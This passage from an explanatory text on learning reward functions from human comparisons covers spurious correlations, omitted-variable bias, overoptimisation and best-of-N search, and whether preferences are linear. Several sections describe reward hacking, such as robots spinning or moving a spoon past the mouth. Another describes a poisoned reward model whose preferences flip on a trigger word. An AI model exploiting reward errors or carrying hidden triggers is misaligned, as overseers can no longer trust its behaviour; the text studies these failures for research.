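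If the learner chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, it divides the credit for the 2-point gap among the features in proportion to the square of each feature's difference. Green and red each differ by 1 and sun by 3, so sun gets 1.64 of the 2 points (9/11). In a wood where the red mushrooms grow in the sun and the green ones in the shade, the learner rates solid red 1.27 points above green and loses 2 points by picking it. A spurious feature that varies widely is therefore more dangerous than one that hardly varies.

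More comparisons between sunny green mushrooms and shady red ones don't help the learner separate the effect of colour from that of sunlight. If a few green mushrooms grow in the shade, more data of the same kind does help, but the learner may need a lot of it. In linear regression with two features whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. The learner therefore needs about 5 times as much data for the same precision at a correlation of 0.9, and about 50 times as much at 0.99.

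A neural network may do worse than this, because it can also get the shape of the reward wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program with access to the true reward compared pairs of attempts, and a small network learned a reward from these comparisons. The researchers then trained the robot to maximise the learned reward.

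| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 comparisons | Success, 52,326 comparisons | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reaching | 97% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| feeding | 98% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| scratching | 93% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 97% |

The accuracy figures are for the networks trained on the most data. These networks scored the robots that failed above the robots trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the learned reward and not from the robots' training.

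In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot spun faster than in any of the training attempts. In the feeding task, nearly every attempt approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

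The 52,326 comparisons in the largest dataset came from only 324 attempts, each paired with every other. More attempts of the same kind helped with the feeding task but did little for the other two. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was also a poor predictor of how well the robots performed, since some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse performance than networks with 98.5%.

When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, performance improved drastically on the reaching task but not on the feeding task. In the feeding task, the network had learned to use the position of the spoon relative to the mouth incorrectly. That input does affect the true reward, so deleting it couldn't fix the error.

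### Comparisons that change one attribute

Another remedy is to add comparisons that break the correlation. The tourist could dye a green mushroom red where it stands and ask the guide about it again. The sun hasn't changed, so any consistent change in her answers must be due to colour.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to do something similar with text. (ReCouPLe, from the previous section, uses stated reasons for the same purpose.) Their method, Crome, starts from existing comparisons between two responses to a question:

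1. A language model names five attributes that should determine the quality of a response to this question, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. For each attribute, it rewrites the rejected response to improve that attribute alone, and rewrites the preferred response to make that attribute worse. Crome labels the better version in each case as preferred.
3. Crome also pairs two responses with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
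4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on these together with the original data.

Rewriting a response to make it clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could still learn to reward length. The ties address this side effect. When both responses are irrelevant to the question, length and layout are among the few differences left between them, and the tie trains the reward model to give these no value by themselves.

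Srivastava and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which every attribute is coded +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. This halves each weight, because going from −1 to +1 is a change of 2. There are k causal attributes, which affect the true reward, and ℓ spurious ones, which don't. The true reward is a weighted sum of causal attributes and products of two causal attributes. The learner isn't told which attributes are spurious, so it fits a weight for every attribute and every product of two attributes.

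Suppose a rewrite changes the causal attribute C from −1 to +1 and leaves every other attribute unchanged. The difference in C is 2 and the difference in any spurious attribute S is 0, so the weight on S can't explain why the new version is better. The product C·S also changes, by 2 if S is +1 and by −2 if S is −1. A single rewrite can't separate the effect of C from that of C·S, but a set of rewrites that includes both values of S can.

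The learner then chooses, among all weights that fit these differences, the ones with the smallest sum of absolute values. With high probability, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

A · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m)),

where m is the number of rewrites and A is the total size of the true weights after we leave out the largest few. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm, so in theory the learner can cope with a huge number of them without knowing what they are.

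We can learn little about Crome itself from this guarantee. In the proof, "the largest few" means fewer than k/80 weights, so with five attributes it means none. A is then the total size of all the weights, and the term 4/k doesn't shrink with more rewrites. The analysis also assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, although Crome needs its ties because this happens. The analysis explains why changing one attribute at a time should help, but whether it does has to be tested.

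The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses taken from other questions.

| Method | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
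| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety, and it does worse than RRM on hard chat questions. When the reward model reads both responses together, Crome's overall lead grows to 5.3 points.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested these models on reWordBench, which paraphrases the comparisons or adds irrelevant text to them. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM. Crome's lead on altered text therefore seems to come mostly from being more accurate in general, and only partly from losing less accuracy when the text is changed.

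People don't evaluate the rewritten responses, so the labels are only as good as the language model's judgments of quality. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a table, and the language model lists format as an attribute that matters. That is reasonable for this question, but elsewhere the paper gives formatting as a typical spurious attribute, so no fixed list can separate the attributes that matter from the spurious ones for every question.

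### Naming the shortcut, or asking many people

A designer who already suspects a particular feature can penalise it directly. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for features such as length and an agreeable tone. Their method, PRISM, adds several terms to the training loss, including the squared correlation between the learned reward and each named feature.

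This can also remove real information. If green mushrooms usually grow in the sun, the true reward is correlated with sun. A learner can bring the correlation to zero only by undervaluing green or by giving sun a negative weight, and either leads to mistakes in a wood where colour and sun are unrelated.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when the data alone determine which properties are genuine. They treat a text as the product of hidden properties, some genuine and some spurious. They prove that a learner can recover the hidden properties that are statistically independent of the spurious influence if the designer has a measure of that influence, such as length, and it affects the other hidden properties strongly enough. In the sunny patches, however, colour isn't independent of sun, so colour would count as spurious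 under the theorem.

When nobody knows what the spurious influence is, Ng and colleagues rely on differences between people. Suppose every guide cares about colour and texture, but some also favour sunny spots and others favour large caps. The learner can then recover what all the guides have in common, in the sense that it finds a set of numbers carrying the same information as colour and texture. The proof assumes that each guide's reward is linear in the hidden properties and that their weights vary enough. It also needs two assumptions about the guides:

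- Every guide responds to every genuine property.
- No spurious property influences all of them.

If all the guides are drawn to sunny spots, adding more guides of the same kind will never reveal that influence. If some of them don't care about texture, the method drops texture from the shared reward, even though it matters to the others. Ng and colleagues' experiments cover only the case where the designer can measure the spurious influence, so this second theorem remains untested.

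### A feature the learner never recorded

Suppose some mushrooms smell of aniseed, which adds 3 points to their reward, and the tourist has no sense of smell. In the training patches, 90% of the blue mushrooms and 10% of the others smell of aniseed, whatever their texture.

Let z be 1 if a mushroom smells and 0 if not, and let γ be the weight of the smell, here 3. The true reward is w·φ + γz. In the training patches, the recorded features partly predict the smell, so we can write z = δ·φ + e. Here δ·φ is the best linear prediction of z, and e is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the features. The reward is then

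w·φ + γ(δ·φ + e) = (w + γδ)·φ + γe.

A learner that fits a linear reward by least squares therefore learns w + γδ instead of w. Statisticians call the extra term γδ *omitted-variable bias*. It is the weight of the missing feature times how much that feature changes with the recorded ones. The probability of smelling is 0.8 higher for blue mushrooms than for red ones, so blue's learned weight rises by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 relative to red's. Blue's true weight is 2 below red's, but its learned weight is 0.4 above red's.

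Comparisons give a similar result. Averaged over the possible smells, a guide with β = 1 picks a solid blue mushroom over a solid red one 61% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.46 under the Bradley-Terry formula.

More data from these patches makes the learner more certain of the wrong weight. A test on new comparisons from the same patches wouldn't reveal the problem, because blue mushrooms there are worth 0.4 points more than red ones on average. But in a wood where no mushroom smells, the learner averages 1.44 points per patch instead of 1.75. If no green mushrooms grow there either, it averages −0.5 points, compared with 0.3 for a learner with the true weights. If the link between colour and smell reverses, so that 10% of blue mushrooms smell and 90% of the others do, the error in the gap between blue and red doubles to 4.8 points.

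Tien and colleagues saw a severe case when they hid the food from the network in the feeding task. The robot succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the network observed everything relevant. It brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed only to learn the reward. Without it, the network gave extra weight to the distance from the mouth, which matters, and to the angle of a joint, which doesn't.

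### Finding out that something is missing

If a guide who never errs prefers a solid blue mushroom to a solid red one in one patch and the red one in the next, she must be responding to something the learner hasn't recorded. If the guide makes mistakes, the learner can't tell the effect of an unrecorded feature from noise unless it shows her the same two mushrooms again. In the aniseed example, she would repeat her answer 64% of the time, assuming she has forgotten her first answer, but only 53% of the time if shown two other mushrooms with the same recorded features. Because the recorded features are identical, the difference must come from something unrecorded about the individual mushrooms.

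This check shows that a feature is missing but not which one. The learner can ask the guide what else differed between the mushrooms. If it has a suitable sensor, it can also ask her to sort some examples from the weakest smell to the strongest, and fit a function that predicts her order from the sensor's readings. The function's output becomes a new feature.

A network can fail to learn a reward even when it receives all the information it needs. In the scratching task, it didn't learn the combination of contact, movement and force that made a scratch successful, even with more data, a larger network and error-free preferences. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one yes-or-no input recording whether the robot had scratched the itch. They suggest combining reward learning with methods that learn high-level features like this, such as one Bobu and colleagues proposed in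 2021.

Caution helps less here than in inverse reward design, where the robot could at least sense that lava was unfamiliar. To a tourist who can't smell, a wood without aniseed looks exactly like the training patches, so the tourist has no reason to be cautious there.

### Why the winner tends to be overestimated

The bias towards overestimated actions arises even if the learner's estimates are right on average. Suppose all the available actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The action with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest error, so its reward is overestimated by an average of 1.54 among 10 actions and 2.51 among 100.

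This doesn't by itself make searching harmful. If the true rewards also vary with a standard deviation of 1, picking the action with the highest estimated reward out of 100 gains 1.77 points on average, although the estimated gain is 3.55. Considering more actions increases both numbers.

Search becomes harmful when the largest errors fall on rare, bad actions. Suppose 99% of actions are familiar. Their true rewards vary as before, and the learner knows them exactly. The other 1% are unfamiliar and all worth −3, and the learner's estimates of them are right on average but have a standard deviation of 5. Given two actions at random, the learner ranks them correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet the average true reward of the action it picks changes roughly as follows:

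| Number of actions to choose from | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of the learner's choice | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −3.0 |

A set of ten actions seldom includes an unfamiliar one. A set of 10,000 includes about a hundred, and the most overestimated of them has an estimated value of about 9.5, far higher than any familiar action. The learner then almost always picks an unfamiliar action and has a regret of nearly 7 points, despite its excellent accuracy. The robots of Tien and colleagues failed in a similar way, because optimisation pushed them towards movements absent from the network's training data.

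More comparisons between randomly chosen actions would help, but slowly, because only about 2% of them would involve an unfamiliar action. If the training data contain no unfamiliar actions, collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

Language model developers often use this kind of search, called *best-of-N*, in which the model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a regret bound for this method that depends on the reward model's largest error. Sampling a response from a softmax over the scores, instead of always taking the top one, can reduce the harm when the reward model is poor.

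### How hard to optimise

Training a language model on a learned reward is a softer form of the same search. In the standard theory, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × exp(estimated reward / τ).

Training optimises harder at a lower temperature τ. Overestimating a response's reward by 1 point multiplies its probability by 2.7 at τ = 1 and by 55 at τ = 0.25, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

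*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses what this does to a neural network's errors. It uses a *single-index model*, in which each response is a list of random numbers and its reward is a curve applied to one weighted sum of them. The network must learn both the weights and the curve from noisy rewards. Higuchi and colleagues judge the network by the true reward earned after optimisation, because a small average error on the original responses doesn't guarantee that this reward will be high.

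A lower temperature τ makes it possible to favour good responses more strongly, but it also amplifies the network's errors. If the curve has an ordinary rounded peak, the part of the bound that comes from limited data grows as τ^(−1.375) when τ falls, and shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples. Halving the temperature would therefore require about 45 times as much data to keep this part of the bound the same, even if coverage did not get worse.

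The loss can be larger when training examples are weighted by an imperfect reward model, which is closer to practice. Higuchi and colleagues suggest setting a tolerable level of learning error, then choosing the best temperature that stays within it. Their results are upper bounds, so the actual losses may be smaller.

Some errors in the learned reward even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a model that starts out more likely to give a mediocre response than the best one. Training on the true reward first makes the mediocre response more common, and progress then stalls for a long time. If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score, training moves directly to the best one. The effect of an error therefore depends on where training starts as well as on the error's size.

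Pessimism, described earlier, keeps the search close to the data, but simple versions of it can fail. Tien and colleagues penalised the robot for leaving the training data, using another network to estimate how far it was from the data. The robot exploited this network's errors too, and its performance got worse.

A more direct approach is to ask about the behaviour that the search finds. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares behaviour that is optimal under the current reward with a reference policy's behaviour, and uses the person's preferences to correct the reward. For linear rewards and Bradley-Terry answers, the paper bounds this method's regret to within a constant factor of the regret from asking about the most uncertain pairs. The bound assumes that both behaviours could still be optimal given the answers so far, and that comparing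 them is nearly as informative as the best possible question. In the example with unfamiliar actions, almost every question under this method would concern an action that the learner had overestimated.

### Reward models for language models under shifted data

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests how easily small changes to a text reverse a reward model's preference. It mainly uses 2,312 human-labelled pairs of responses from a harmlessness dataset. The researchers tried two kinds of change on each pair that a reward model ranked correctly. In one, GPT-4o reworded both responses for up to 15 rounds, focusing on the words that most affected the score. In the other, the researchers added a warning to the better response, such as a note that it may be harmful, and an endorsement to the worse one.

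| Reward model | Accuracy before changes | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62% | 41% | 36% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 4B) | 64% | 38% | 33% |
| Beaver 7B | 53% | 53% | 76% |
| Poisoned 7B | 74% | 31% | 27% |

The two Skywork models are among the best on RewardBench, yet changing a few words reversed about two fifths of their correct preferences. These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so ordinary rewording would cause fewer reversals. They are still relevant to optimisation, which is also a search, though for high scores rather than failures. The added phrases are weaker evidence, because a reader could reasonably treat a warning as part of the response.

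"Poisoned 7B" is a reward model with a planted spurious feature. A tenth of its training examples trained it to prefer the wrong response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Adding that word to prompts reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences. More data from the same source would contain the same trigger and so would only strengthen the fault.

Before any changes, the two Skywork models scored the true answer higher only 28% of the time on questions that test truthfulness, which is worse than guessing. High accuracy on a general benchmark evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of comparison.

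The researchers also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that translates another network's internal activity into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. A small correction based on these features restored 81% and 95% of the preferences reversed by added phrases in the two Skywork models, but only 21% and 33% of those reversed by rewording. An added phrase activates a few recognisable features, whereas rewording has more diffuse effects.

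*RMGAP* (2026) tests 24 reward models on a different kind of shift, in which users want different things from a response. Most benchmarks use one fixed standard of quality, so they can't measure whether a reward model adjusts to the user. When the researchers paraphrased the inputs, reward models that output a single score tended to be both accurate and consistent, while models that write out a judgement more often had one at the expense of the other.

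Training on a narrow set of comparisons can also change a reward model's scores on unrelated questions. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that when reward models were trained on 1,000 pairs in which the label favoured the harmful response, the preference for harmful responses carried over to general, open-ended questions. A harmless preference for politer responses, trained in the same way, did not carry over. Language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs changed much less than the reward models, so a developer who checked only the language model could miss the damage.

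## Whether people's preferences fit a linear model

A reward model can fail because its data are biased or because the person's preferences don't fit the kind of reward the learner assumes. A linear reward describes a person well only if each feature adds the same amount whatever else is present, the learner can record the features that matter to her, and her weights stay the same across states and over time. If the learner trained on other people's answers, their weights also have to resemble hers.

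### Why linear models predict so well

In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed using linear models to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. By 1979, psychologists had tried this on many kinds of expert. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) brought together five studies in which people predicted a number, such as a student's later grades, from several others, such as test scores. The table shows how closely each kind of prediction correlated with the actual values.

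| Task | Judges | Linear model of each judge | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

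The linear model of a judge did better than the judge in every study. The usual explanation is that the model applies her policy without her lapses, which is also what a reward learner is meant to do with noisy choices. But models with random weights did about as well as models fitted to the judges, provided each weight had the right sign. So the fitted models' success is weak evidence that they captured what the judges cared about.

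Dawes explains this with a *flat maximum*, meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. In the mushroom world, the earlier learner that gave colour and texture equal credit lost so little on typical patches because its rewards correlate 0.95 with the true ones.

The maximum is flat only if the attributes aren't negatively correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y instead have a correlation of −0.8, the two scores are uncorrelated. Real options often have negatively correlated attributes. For example, cheap flights tend to be slow, and airlines don't offer slow, expensive flights for long. Wrong weights then lead to much worse choices than the table suggests.

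The ellipses are the most informative test of additivity. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, shape and greyness. Each attribute affects this value only in combination with another, yet the equal-weight model correlated 0.97 with the true values. The model worked because more of each attribute always raised the value, whatever the levels of the others. Dawes calls such a relationship *conditionally monotone*. The earlier mushroom example would break this condition, because spots are a good sign on green mushrooms but a sign of poison on red ones.

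Most of these studies are about judgments of fact, which can be checked against the right answers. A person's own preferences have no separate record of right answers, so nobody can check whether the smoothed model is closer to what she wants than her choices are.

### Choosing by elimination

Psychologists who fitted linear models to people's judgments didn't necessarily believe that people reached those judgments by adding anything up. Amos Tversky proposed a different process in 1972, called *elimination by aspects*. As *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes it, a person thinks of the most important feature an option should have and discards every option without it, then does the same with the next feature until one option is left.

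In Tversky's version the order is partly random, and she picks each feature with a probability proportional to its weight. Features that all the options share can't eliminate anything, so they drop out. For two options this gives

P(a over b) = U(a) / (U(a) + U(b)),

where U(a) is the total weight of the features that a has and b lacks, and U(b) the reverse.

Weights can't be negative here, so this example uses a different guide, who gives green a weight of 6, red 4, spots 1 and everything else 0. She picks striped green over spotted red 6/11 of the time, or about 55%. She picks striped green over solid red 60% of the time, and spotted red over solid red every time, because only the spots distinguish them.

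In each pair, she more often picks the mushroom whose weights have the larger sum. Elimination by aspects always has this property when there are two options, so a linear reward can order every pair correctly. But if the learner fits that reward with the Bradley-Terry formula and the three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting scores are 1.64 for spotted red, 1.17 for striped green and 0 for solid red, which puts the top two in the wrong order. Xing's example of uneven attention fails in the same way, but for a different reason.

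Adding a third option makes the problem worse. Suppose a solid green mushroom joins the striped green and the spotted red. The guide still thinks of green 6 times out of 11, but now splits those picks between two green mushrooms. She picks spotted red 45% of the time and each green one 27%, so the most popular choice is no longer the one with the largest sum. Softmax can't produce this change, because under softmax the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available. This principle is called *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews it along with other principles that people's choices can violate, and argues that many of the violations are related.

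Some shortcuts for making choices don't correspond to any reward. Suppose a traveller takes the cheaper of two flights unless the prices are within $50 of each other, in which case she takes the more comfortable one. Flight A costs $100, B $140 and C $180, and comfort rises with price. She prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people consistently and predictably make circular choices like these under specified conditions. Later researchers have disputed how common such choices are.

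It is hard to tell from people's choices whether they add up attributes or eliminate options. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) simulated someone who compares two job candidates on a single attribute, picked at random with probability proportional to its importance. Logistic regression on these choices gave nearly the same weights as for someone who weighs all the attributes every time.

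The two processes predict different response times. A person who looks at one attribute should answer faster when the candidates differ widely on individual attributes, even if the differences cancel out overall. If the person adds up all the attributes, response time should depend only on the overall difference.

Atun and colleagues tested whether people choose by adding up weighted scores. They had 54 people choose between candidates with three to five scores from 1 to 9. With three scores, the instructions gave importance weights of 3, 2 and 1. When the weighted sum and the most important attribute favored different candidates, between 63% and 69% of participants mostly chose as if they were adding. Some of them chose more accurately than they could have by following one attribute. Among the rest, response time had close to zero correlation with the spread of the score differences (0.05,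 0.01 and −0.02 for three, four and five attributes), as expected if they were adding. People typically answered in 1.5 seconds.

Most people can quickly add up several attributes when a table lists them, though roughly a third of the participants in the experiment relied mostly on one attribute. The experiment can't show whether people's own preferences are additive, because the experimenters supplied the weights and told participants after each choice whether they were right.

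### Interactions in fifteen million dilemmas

Small experiments may lack the data to detect interactions between features. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed 15.2 million choices from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should hit. Each choice was between two groups of pedestrians, drawn from twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a criminal or a dog.

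They started with a linear reward and softmax choice. The reward had a weight for each kind of character and penalties for making the car swerve and for pedestrians crossing illegally. They compared this model with a neural network that could learn any interaction, then added features to the linear model by hand until it matched the network's performance.

| Model | Accuracy on new choices |
|---|---|
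| characters only | 71.9% |
| characters, swerving and illegal crossing (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| plus contrasts such as humans against animals | 76.4% |
| plus combinations of up to three features | 76.8% |
| neural network (over 3,000 parameters) | 76.8% |

No model could have reached 100% accuracy, because people disagree. Predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma would have been about 80.4% accurate, though Agrawal and colleagues calculated this figure on the same data they used to determine the majorities.

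On average, then, additivity lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, but the errors aren't spread evenly. In one dilemma, the car would hit a person crossing illegally unless it swerved into an animal crossing legally. The penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal, so the additive model predicted that 70% of people would let the car hit the person. Only 30% of the 2,541 people who saw a dilemma of this kind did so, which means a car that maximised the additive reward would have made the choice most people rejected.

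Agrawal and colleagues fixed this with a feature for dilemmas between humans and animals, but then found that it didn't work for criminals, whom people protected less. Another interaction involved children. If a girl faces an old woman, adding an adult woman to each side changes nothing under an additive reward, because the two adults cancel out. People did treat the two dilemmas alike when the girl's side was crossing legally. When it was crossing illegally, they penalised that side more if it included an adult, presumably because they don't blame a child for breaking the rule.

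To find such patterns, the researchers compared the linear model's predictions with the network's instead of with the raw answers. The linear model's largest error against the raw answers was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. Between 11% and 26% made that choice in 44 similar dilemmas, which suggests that the 99.4% figure was a fault in the data.

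They also ran three preregistered experiments on new participants. In all eighteen comparisons, criminals facing a dog were saved 11% to 28% less often than other humans. The results for children matched the predictions in ten of twelve tests. These interactions are real at the group level, but some of them could come from pooling people's answers. If individuals have additive rewards with different weights, the average of their choices generally doesn't follow an additive softmax model.

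Adding features by hand restores linearity, but the number of candidates grows quickly. A simple coding of the Moral Machine gives more than 11,000 combinations of three features. Some useful features also describe both sides of a dilemma, so a learner can't give them a fixed weight when it scores one action by itself.

### Finding features in the preference data of language models

A pedestrian in the Moral Machine has a short list of properties, but a language model's response does not, so earlier studies chose the properties in advance. In 2023, for example, Sharma and colleagues used a regression on chosen attributes to study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This approach can only find preferences that researchers have already thought of.

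Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the features automatically. Their method, WIMHF, works as follows:

1. Convert both responses into lists of numbers with a standard text-embedding model, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and ask it what distinguishes the responses. Keep the description only if a second language model can use it to predict the feature's values on other pairs.
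4. Fit a logistic regression of the annotators' choices on each feature, together with the difference in length.

The first three steps don't use the annotators' choices. They give the dataset's *measurable preferences*, the ways the two responses in a pair differ. The last step gives the *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict which response people chose. A feature that never differs within a pair can't be an expressed preference, however much the annotators care about it.

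Researchers can check a dataset's coverage before paying anyone to label it. In two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people followed the same instructions to have conversations about values. The paired responses in PRISM came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Those in Community Alignment came from one model that the researchers had prompted to express diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice. A learner trained on PRISM would have much less evidence about how people respond to such differences in content.

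Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows some of the expressed preferences. Each is measured as the change in how often a response wins when it has the feature, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
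| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| Reddit | informal language or slang | +7% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34% |

Together, a dataset's features achieve about two thirds of a black-box reward model's improvement over guessing. The features had an average *AUC* of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The features also overlap with the reasons people give for their choices. Among 5,000 choices in Community Alignment with a written explanation, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features.

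The missing third could come from features that don't fit in the 32 slots or from interactions between features, which a sum can't express, and the result doesn't show which. The individual effects could also have omitted-variable bias, because the regression takes one feature at a time and controls only for length.

For example, annotators tended to disfavour responses that discussed sustainability. About three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the responses, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A linear reward with a fixed negative weight on sustainability would lower the score of a response about it even when the user had asked about it.

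### Relabelling the refusals

On Chatbot Arena, the largest effect was the penalty for refusing. In the comparisons where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a harmful request while the other often complied, and people overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its scores on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly. A developer can therefore use a readable feature to find the examples that cause a fault, which is hard to do with a black-box model.

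The original labels recorded the voters' preference accurately enough, but the developers replaced it with their own, so the result isn't a better estimate of what the voters wanted. A linear model of the feedback made that decision visible and easy to carry out, but provided no way to judge whether it was right.

### One weight vector per person

Pooling everyone's answers can hide preferences completely. Suppose half the guides value spots at +1 and the other half at −1. In the pooled data, spotted and solid mushrooms win equally often, so the learned weight for spots is zero, which is wrong for every guide. These answers also give a neural network that learns its own features no training signal to represent texture.

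*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same features for everyone but different weights for each person. Person h's reward is w_h·φ(a), where a network computes the features φ(a). Training fits the network and all the raters' weights together, from comparisons labelled with the rater's identity. For a new person, the learner keeps the network fixed and fits only w_h, using the logistic regression described earlier.

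How many people does this need? Barreto and colleagues bound the difference between a model's average loss on the training answers and its loss over the whole population. With m raters giving n answers each, and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here g = ln(2/δ), V₁ is how much the loss varies between one person's answers, and V₂ is how much the average loss varies between people. More answers per person shrink only the V₁ term.

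Suppose V₁ is 0.04, V₂ is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 100 raters and 100 answers each, the bound is 0.043. Unlimited answers from the same 100 raters would only bring it down to 0.042. Spreading the original 10,000 answers over 10,000 raters brings it down to 0.006. Taken literally, this means asking each person one question. But the bound applies to a model chosen in advance, and a learner needs several answers from the same person to estimate her weights, so a real project has to compromise. (A second bound covers models fitted to the data and depends on m and n in the same way.)

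In the main experiments, simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The learner had to discover these properties from comparisons. With ten answers from a new user, it predicted her other choices correctly about 70% of the time, and it improved with 30. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not improve it, as the example of the spots would suggest. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the ten answers in their prompts, did no better than chance, though both models are now several generations old.

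These simulated users were built to have linear rewards, so the results show that the method can find such rewards, but not that real people have them. A second set of experiments used eight or ten existing reward models in place of users. The method matched or significantly beat the alternatives in most cases. The examples were selected because at least three of the models differed from the majority on them. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, since each reward model already averages over many people.

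Movva and colleagues found that individual annotators in the Community Alignment dataset differed most in the weight they gave to paragraphs over bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting a personal weight for this feature alone, using up to 16 of a person's conversations, raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but fitting chosen features lets a developer personalise layout without personalising political content.

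That choice requires named features. In the model of Barreto and colleagues, the weights have no fixed meaning, because the network could mix its features differently, adjust everybody's weights to compensate, and predict the same choices. Two people with similar weight vectors have similar preferences, but nobody can work out what a person values from a single weight.

### The same person a week later

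Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested whether a person's weights stay the same. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session.

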